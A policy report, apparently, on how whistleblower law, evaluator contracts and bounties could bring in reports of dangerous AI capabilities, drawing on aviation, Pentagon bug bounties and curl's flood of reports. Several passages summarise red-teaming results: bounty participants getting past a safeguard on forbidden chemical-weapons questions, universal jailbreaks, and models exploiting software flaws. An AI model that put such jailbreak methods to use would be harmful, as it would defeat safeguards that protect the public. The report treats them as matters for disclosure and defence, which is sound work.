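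A developer could avoid these terms by hiring an evaluator that doesn't ask for them, so they will work best if all leading developers adopt them together or a law requires them. Companies could include a right to report in their contracts with the outside safety auditors they are to hire under the White House accord. If those contracts require total secrecy, the auditors may discover dangerous capabilities that nobody else hears about.

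Developers reasonably fear that an evaluator will reveal their secrets to a competitor. The terms limit that risk by naming one confidential recipient and excluding the information a competitor would most want. They don't let an evaluator post its findings online or warn another client directly.

### Trade-secret immunity

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing that the public cannot see. A company that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee, contractor or consultant who did not receive the notice.

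The immunity's most important limit for capability reports is that it requires a suspected violation. An engineer probably qualifies if she gives test results to the state because she thinks the company lied about them, but probably not if she does so only because the model is dangerous.

The immunity also covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers, not to journalists or an independent coordinator. The act allows "indirect" disclosure to an official, which might cover a report that an independent centre passes on, but finders should not have to rely on an untested reading. The immunity does not excuse someone who broke into a restricted folder to get the evidence, and because it applies only to trade-secret claims, a company might still sue for breach of contract.

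Congress could fix the main problem by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and by adding a recognised coordinator to the permitted recipients. Until then, staff too are safest leaving trade secrets out of their reports.

### Internal channels, hotlines and direct reports

Staff can report inside the company, use an anonymous hotline or go directly to the government. An internal report is often the fastest way to reduce a danger because managers can delay a release the same day, but they can also ignore the report. SB 53 tries to make this harder by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal process, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, that director does not receive it. If the company plans to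 release the model in three weeks, a monthly update could still arrive after the release.

An employee may use SB 53's anonymous reporting process in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone could therefore use the process properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated. The law also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person who reported, which may be easy if only six people saw a test result.

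Companies have made some additional promises in published policies. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline and recognises that staff may report to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff would have a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and that non-disparagement clauses would not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which lets applicants compare them before accepting a job. But a company can rewrite its policy, and a process for reporting breaches does not clearly cover reports of a dangerous capability when no one has breached the policy.

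An outside hotline lets people report without going through the company's managers. California's attorney general runs one and refers calls to the appropriate authority, but SB 53 does not require the attorney general to keep callers anonymous or their reports confidential. The EU's tool offers better protection in this respect, though officials may be left with questions they cannot answer if an anonymous reporter never checks for replies.

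A named report to an official is easier to follow up and gives the employee a clearer record of who reported what and when, which can serve as evidence in court if the company later retaliates. It also exposes the employee most. Someone who is unsure whether a finding is serious can first ask an independent expert. AIWI's service, Third Opinion, lets insiders do this anonymously without revealing confidential information.

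### One employee under two laws

Nora, a hypothetical engineer, builds coding tools for a large AI developer in San Francisco. She has an H-1B visa and $1.5 million in unvested shares. She tests an unreleased model and finds that, with one general instruction, it takes control of a simulated hospital network in 9 of 12 attempts. Her manager leaves this result out of the draft risk summary, which states that the model gives attackers no significant help. The company will publish the summary with the model in three weeks.

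Nora is probably not a "covered employee" under SB 53, because her job is to build products. Even if she is, the company could argue that the law doesn't cover the attack because a criminal directing the model would count as human oversight. Her best reply is that the model needed only one instruction. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that a single attack could do harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

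She has a safer route. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and any employee can report a violation. If the company promised in its framework that specialists would examine results like hers before release, and has decided to skip that step, she can report it now. Otherwise she may have to wait until the company publishes the false summary, which would be too late to give defenders a head start.

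Nora should read the framework, show her notes to a lawyer, and write to someone with the authority to investigate. Her letter should name the promise she thinks the company is breaking. If she gets no useful answer within a few days, she can report to the attorney general. She should describe the test and its result without attaching the model's code. Because she suspects a violation, the trade-secret immunity should cover the report.

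If the company fires her, it will have to prove that it would have fired her even if she had not reported, and a judge may order it to keep her on while the case continues. SB 53 does not mention visas, but that order could also help with hers. Nobody can tell her in advance whether she would recover her shares.

Suppose Nora does the same job in an EU country that has adopted only the directive's minimum protections, and the company plans to sell the model in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. If the company is about to release the model without doing so, she can report a likely breach to the AI Office immediately, without telling her manager. Her protection no longer depends on her job title, and she does not have to estimate how many people might die.

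She could also go public if the AI Office did nothing, but the usual three-month wait would end long after the release. To go public sooner, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was imminent or that one of the directive's other exceptions applied. If her husband worked at the same company, the directive would protect him from retaliation too.

Her position would be weaker if the company had examined the result, added strong safeguards and described the capability honestly in its summary. She would then have nothing to report under SB 53's rules on violations or under the directive, although hospitals might still need a private warning before the release. If she worked for an outside evaluator in California, SB 53 would not protect her from the developer in either case, so her right to give that warning would depend on her employer's contract.

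## Whether protected channels bring in more useful reports

Supporters of legal protection expect people who now stay silent to report, and defenders to learn things they would otherwise miss. No channel for AI capabilities has run long enough to test this, but similar systems in aviation, cybersecurity and child protection have. In those systems, protection seems to remove one reason for silence but rarely brings in useful reports by itself. Pay, better tools and a recipient who acts on reports seem to matter at least as much.

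### Aviation reports and limited immunity

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed in Virginia. A United Airlines crew had been through a similar incident that October, but United shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, began a reporting programme the following May. Within a year it had handed the work to NASA, which had no part in enforcement, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

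The system protects people in two ways, the first of which is confidentiality. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter as proof of submission, and destroys the original report.

The second is limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years and reported this one within ten days.

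Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total passed two million. But the immunity has existed almost from the start, so there is no earlier period without it to compare, and more air traffic and online forms would have raised the numbers anyway. In 2020, with the immunity still in place, reports fell by 39%, presumably because the pandemic grounded aircraft.

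The number of reports is also a poor measure of their value. NASA sends an alert to airports, regulators or others when a report describes a hazard. Its figures imply roughly one alert for every 190 reports before 2014, and one for every 600 in the ten years after that. A graph of rising report numbers doesn't show this threefold fall in alerts per report. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that recent reports are worse, since several can describe the same event and researchers use them for other purposes. An aviation reference entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, also warns against treating the reports as a representative sample of what happens in the air.

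NASA cannot make repairs itself, so it relies on others to respond to its alerts. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather and move it closer to the runway.

The immunity suits pilots because they are often reporting their own mistakes. An AI company that reports a danger it created is in a similar position. The university team that tested Model B has done nothing wrong, so it needs protection for the testing itself. The ten-day condition is worth copying for both, since it rewards people for reporting quickly.

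### Flaws in government systems

In 2016 the US Defense Department ran a pilot called Hack the Pentagon, which invited the public to look for flaws in some of its websites. According to a Department of Defense document, 1,410 participants submitted 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid and unique. The pilot cost $150,000, or about $1,090 for each valid, unique report. Because it offered permission, money and a famous target together, its results cannot show which of them mattered.

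Nearly 1,200 of the people who signed up for Hack the Pentagon had never used HackerOne's platform, according to the company's *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*, though some may have been experienced researchers who worked elsewhere. Most of those who signed up did not report anything. Just over 250 submitted at least one report, according to an official account published by the Belfer Center.

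The department then opened a permanent channel that offers legal safety and public recognition but no money. For *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*, The Record interviewed one of the channel's prizewinners, a student in India, who prefers events that pay but values being able to report safely. He said that some hackers who used to deface the department's websites now send it their findings. This is one person's account, but it describes the change that protection is meant to produce.

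The channel had received 58,981 reports by February 2026, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026). In 2020, CISA ordered civilian agencies to set up similar channels. SC Media covers the results of their shared platform through 2022, and CyberMaterial's *CISA Remediates 870 Vulnerabilities in 2023* (2024) covers those for 2023.

| Programme | Reports | Valid or actionable | Share |
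|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 (paid) | 1,189 | 138 | 12% |
| Pentagon's permanent channel, to February 2026 (unpaid) | 58,981 | 31,835 | 54% |
| Hack U.S., one week in 2022 (paid) | 648 | 349 | 54% |
| Civilian agencies' platform, to end of 2022 | 4,091 | 1,330 | 33% |
| Civilian agencies' platform, 2023 | 7,058 | 1,094 | 16% |

The programmes define a good report differently. Hack the Pentagon excluded duplicates, for example, and the two civilian figures may not count submissions the same way. The fall from 33% to 16% is therefore only weak evidence that quality dropped as the platform grew.

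Hack U.S. is the most informative row because the department added money for one week to a channel that already protected researchers. The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 270 people took part and earned $110,000 in bounties and awards. They sent 648 reports that week, while the permanent channel received 7,349 in 2022, according to SC Media, or about 141 a week. Pay and publicity together seem to have more than quadrupled the number of weekly reports without lowering the share worth acting on. Some of these people might have reported later without pay, and a week-long contest cannot show what permanent pay would do.

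The permanent channel's history suggests that the number of systems open to testing and finders' spare time also affect how many reports arrive. Monthly reports rose from about 300 to as many as 1,200 during the pandemic, then reached 2,000 after the department expanded the list of systems researchers could test from about 2,400 to 24 million in 2021. By early 2023 they had fallen back to the earlier level, The Record reports, although the wider permission was still in force. Finders' spare time may have mattered as much as their legal position.

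A published policy also needs competent people to run it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) found that the department's disclosure programme was not fully effective.

### A protected system that most users left

The strongest evidence against relying on legal protection alone comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2016 CISA's parent department opened a free automated service for exchanging cyber threat information under the Act's protection from lawsuits. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) tracks what happened next:

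| Year | Participants | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The legal protection did not change during this period, so it can't explain the rise to 2020 or the collapse that followed. The inspector general blames poor outreach for the failure to replace participants. An earlier audit had found that the shared information was often not good enough to act on, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. A company that receives little useful information has little reason to keep contributing, even with legal protection.

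The totals also depend heavily on individual contributors. Most of the fall in 2022 occurred because one federal agency stopped sharing, and most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private company, which supplied 89% of the items in the public collection. Reading only the last column of the table would therefore give the misleading impression that the system had recovered.

Companies that left this service may not have become more secretive, because they can share threats under the Act by other routes. The service also exchanges millions of pieces of technical data, which is very different from warning an official that a model can break into hospitals, so its record may not apply to such warnings. Ten participants told the auditors that they found the service useful, but the other 125 the auditors asked did not answer.

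### When reports outnumber the people who read them

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they discover. Platforms can be fined for knowingly failing to report and are largely protected from lawsuits over their reports, so their safest course is to report anything that might qualify. The national reporting line, the CyberTipline, received more than 36 million reports in 2023.

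O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 Stanford study of the tip line, by Shelby Grossman and colleagues, as a warning about over-reporting. The researchers found that police could not tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic details, and if a platform did not state that an employee had looked at a file, police might need a warrant to open it. One extra answer on the form could save days of work. The tip line still leads to arrests and rescues, so the lack of any duty to report well is a bigger problem than the duty to report itself.

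Open-source software has had a different kind of flood, made up mostly of invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg's curl project paid for reports of security flaws from 2019 to January 2026, spending over $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). More than 15% of submissions were real in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg (2025) estimated that by the middle of that year about a fifth of submissions were obvious AI-written junk, so many of the bad reports were not obviously written by AI.

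Stenberg tried to filter them by asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Other volunteers had the same trouble, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The file-sharing project Nextcloud also suspended its payments, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

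Ending payments seemed to work at first, and submissions to curl dropped. But within a few months they had reached more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and their quality was the best Stenberg had seen. The confirmed share returned to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). At one report a day, that would be about 55 real flaws a year and 310 reports that somebody has to read and reject.

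Curl's finders had no new legal protection and no longer got any money, but their tools had changed, and nearly every report now showed signs of AI help. Pay had probably attracted some of the junk reports, but it cannot explain the whole increase, because Stenberg found no real rise over the same year at other projects that paid, such as Ruby and Rails.

Better tools still produce some reports that are accurate but outside a channel's purpose. Of the 45 findings from an AI scanner that Stenberg (2026) reviewed in November, five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. A capability coordinator can similarly expect accurate reports of things that every recent model can do.

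### Surveys, bounties and discoveries in AI

In 2016, before modern AI, the Commerce Department's NTIA published the best-known survey of security researchers' legal fears. About 60% of the researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor on disclosure. Yet 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so the fear did not stop many of them from disclosing. The respondents chose to take part, and they would not have included people frightened away from research altogether.

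Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems do not report them, or tell only one of the affected developers. They blame the lack of legal protection and the lack of anywhere suitable to send a report, but give no figures showing how much each contributes.

In a private bounty programme that Anthropic described in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single method that would get past a prototype safeguard on all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, although the prize was up to $15,000. That February, the company opened a revised version to the public for about a week. 339 people took part in more than 300,000 conversations, and four of them passed all eight levels. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

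The difference may not be due to the wider pool, because Anthropic had also changed the safeguard in between to make it refuse fewer harmless questions. These results also concern the strength of a safeguard, whereas a capability report describes what the model behind it can do. They do show that success can be rare, since only about 1% of the participants in February succeeded, or one for every 925 hours of work.

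OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss, drew complaints on the forum Hacker News about its non-disclosure agreement and the lack of recourse if OpenAI rejected someone's work. One commenter whose interests suited the bounty thought the agreement was too much to ask. A bounty on these terms may lose the independent researchers it is meant to attract. The agreement also means that outsiders can learn how many people succeeded only if OpenAI tells them.

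Outsiders have found things that developers' own tests did not show. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was poor at building attacks on software. A year later, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 some tools and tested it on 15 published flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given their descriptions and 7% without. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3, an ordinary commercial model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI had tested o3 a month earlier, mainly on practice exercises. The Microsoft researchers who discovered the gap in DNA screening were also outsiders, because other groups had made the design tools they used.

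Safeguards show the same pattern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote the disclosure proposal, and research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. These methods work on a wide range of harmful requests and were made from simple, public ingredients.

These cases give good reason to listen to outsiders but a weaker one to protect them, because all of these outsiders went ahead without a safe harbour designed for capability research. They include a large company and a university, and much of their work used code or tools that were open to anyone. Protection would most help researchers who decided not to begin, and published work doesn't show how many of them there are.

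### What protection changes, and what other things change

Protection seems to matter most to people with a specific legal or professional risk, such as a pilot who has broken a rule, someone who has already hacked into a government website, or an employee on a visa. Without it, they might not report. Protection makes little difference to people who were never at much risk.

Money has a stronger effect on how many people search and when, as Hack U.S. showed. Its effect on quality depends on the terms. That Pentagon contest paid for serious flaws over one week, while curl's offer was open to anyone with no end date, and in 2025 it coincided with a flood of reports that took little effort to write. A capability bounty should therefore pay only for confirmed findings, and should probably limit how many unconfirmed reports a newcomer can have open at once.

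Feedback costs less than either. In the NTIA survey, only 15% of researchers expected a bounty, but 70% expected regular communication about the flaw they reported. NASA has published a monthly newsletter of lessons from pilots since 1979, so pilots can see that somebody reads their reports. The threat-sharing service gave its participants legal protection but often gave them poor information in return, and many left.

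People can report only what their access to a model lets them find, and legal protection does not give outsiders an unreleased model to test. Curl's experience in 2026 suggests that access to better tools can matter more than any change in incentives. A developer may get more warnings about its next model by giving 20 independent researchers early accounts than by promising legal protection to thousands of people who have to wait for the release.

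Protection still matters. Without it, money and access would go mainly to people willing to take legal risks, and they may not be the most careful finders.

### The costs of a wider pool

A wider pool means more people who know how to bring out something dangerous. Some will be careless with their notes, and a few may prefer to sell them. Whether this is worth it depends on the field. Suppose that a share *q* of new finders each produce one useful warning worth *B*, and a share *r* each let a dangerous result escape, doing harm *H*. Protection pays off if

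*qB* > *rH*.

If one new finder in 50 produces a useful warning, and a leak does 100 times as much harm as a warning prevents, then new finders do more good than harm only if fewer than one in 5,000 leaks. That is a demanding standard for strangers with biological findings. In cybersecurity, attackers could often discover leaked information themselves, so a leak may do no more harm than a warning prevents, and the same group could tolerate one leaker in 50. The numbers are invented, but the comparison supports asking researchers in biology to register a test plan first.

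Protection and bounties also lead people to run dangerous tests they would not otherwise run. In Anthropic's public trial, people tried to get help with chemical weapons in 300,000 conversations. The company could monitor all of them and the safeguard blocked most attempts, but nobody would be monitoring if the same people practised on a model they had downloaded.

False alarms take up staff time even when they are easy to dismiss. In 2023 the civilian agencies' platform received nearly 6,000 invalid submissions. Checking them at half an hour each would have occupied almost two people for the year. Capability reports would each take longer to check.

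Overload can also force a recipient to give up secrecy. Since 26 October 2026, curl has told people to report minor flaws in public, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. More than 90% of past submissions fall below the level that the project still handles privately. He accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to use these flaws, but says his team could not otherwise survive the volume. The project had also refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, calls this possibly its best decision in a long while, and by August he knew of no harm from it. A coordinator that holds biological findings could not ask people to report minor ones in public or refuse all reports for a month.

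Finally, a company could use the channel against a competitor, for example by paying testers to search the competitor's model in the weeks before its launch and report everything they find. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June shows how valuable such a report could be to a rival. The coordinator should not refuse a self-interested report, because it can still be true and a competitor has the skill and motive to look hard. It should ask who paid for the work, check the evidence as usual, and request the same tests on the sponsor's own model. If both models have the capability, defenders learn more and the sponsor gains much less.

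### How to tell whether a new channel works

The Pentagon's figures show that a programme can lose track of how many finders it has had. In November 2025 the DoD Cyber Crime Center (2025) reported 7,833 researchers since launch, but three months later it reported 5,607. A running total cannot fall, so at least one figure is wrong or the definition changed. A new coordinator should set its definitions before the first report arrives and publish results every year.

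| Measure | What would show success | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New finders | More confirmed reports from people who had never reported to a developer or agency | Registered accounts |
| New information | Confirmed findings that the developer had not already recorded | All confirmed findings |
| Head start | More days between a report and public knowledge or first misuse | Speed of the first reply |
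| Action | A larger share of serious reports that lead a defender to change something | Number of warnings sent |
| Cost | Fewer staff hours for each serious finding | Cost per report |
| Safety | Few leaks, account closures or lawsuits per 100 finders | Complaints alone |
| Silence | Fewer researchers who say anonymously that they withheld a finding | A rising number of reports |

To measure new information fairly, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its list of known capabilities before the channel opens. It could not then falsely claim that it already knew about an outsider's finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose publishing how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix, so that outsiders can compare developers.

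The coordinator can estimate how many capabilities nobody has reported by using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose contracted evaluators find 20 capabilities in a group of models, independent researchers find 15, and 5 are on both lists. If the two groups search independently, the likely total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. Together they have found 30, so about half remain unreported. Both groups will tend to find the obvious capabilities, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The overlap should shrink if protection brings in different kinds of people.

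To separate the effects of legal protection and payment, developers would have to introduce them at different times. Several developers could adopt the same safe harbour, and a randomly chosen half could add a bounty six months later. The other half would show the effect of protection without payment. Comparing all the developers with their own records from the year before they adopted the safe harbour would give a rougher estimate of what protection itself added.

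Such a trial would need about 430 reports in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the useful share from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is most of a year's reports even at the top of the range O'Brien and colleagues expected, and outsiders would send only a fraction of those. A reliable answer could therefore take several years, though a serious finding from someone who had never dared to report before would be informative much sooner.
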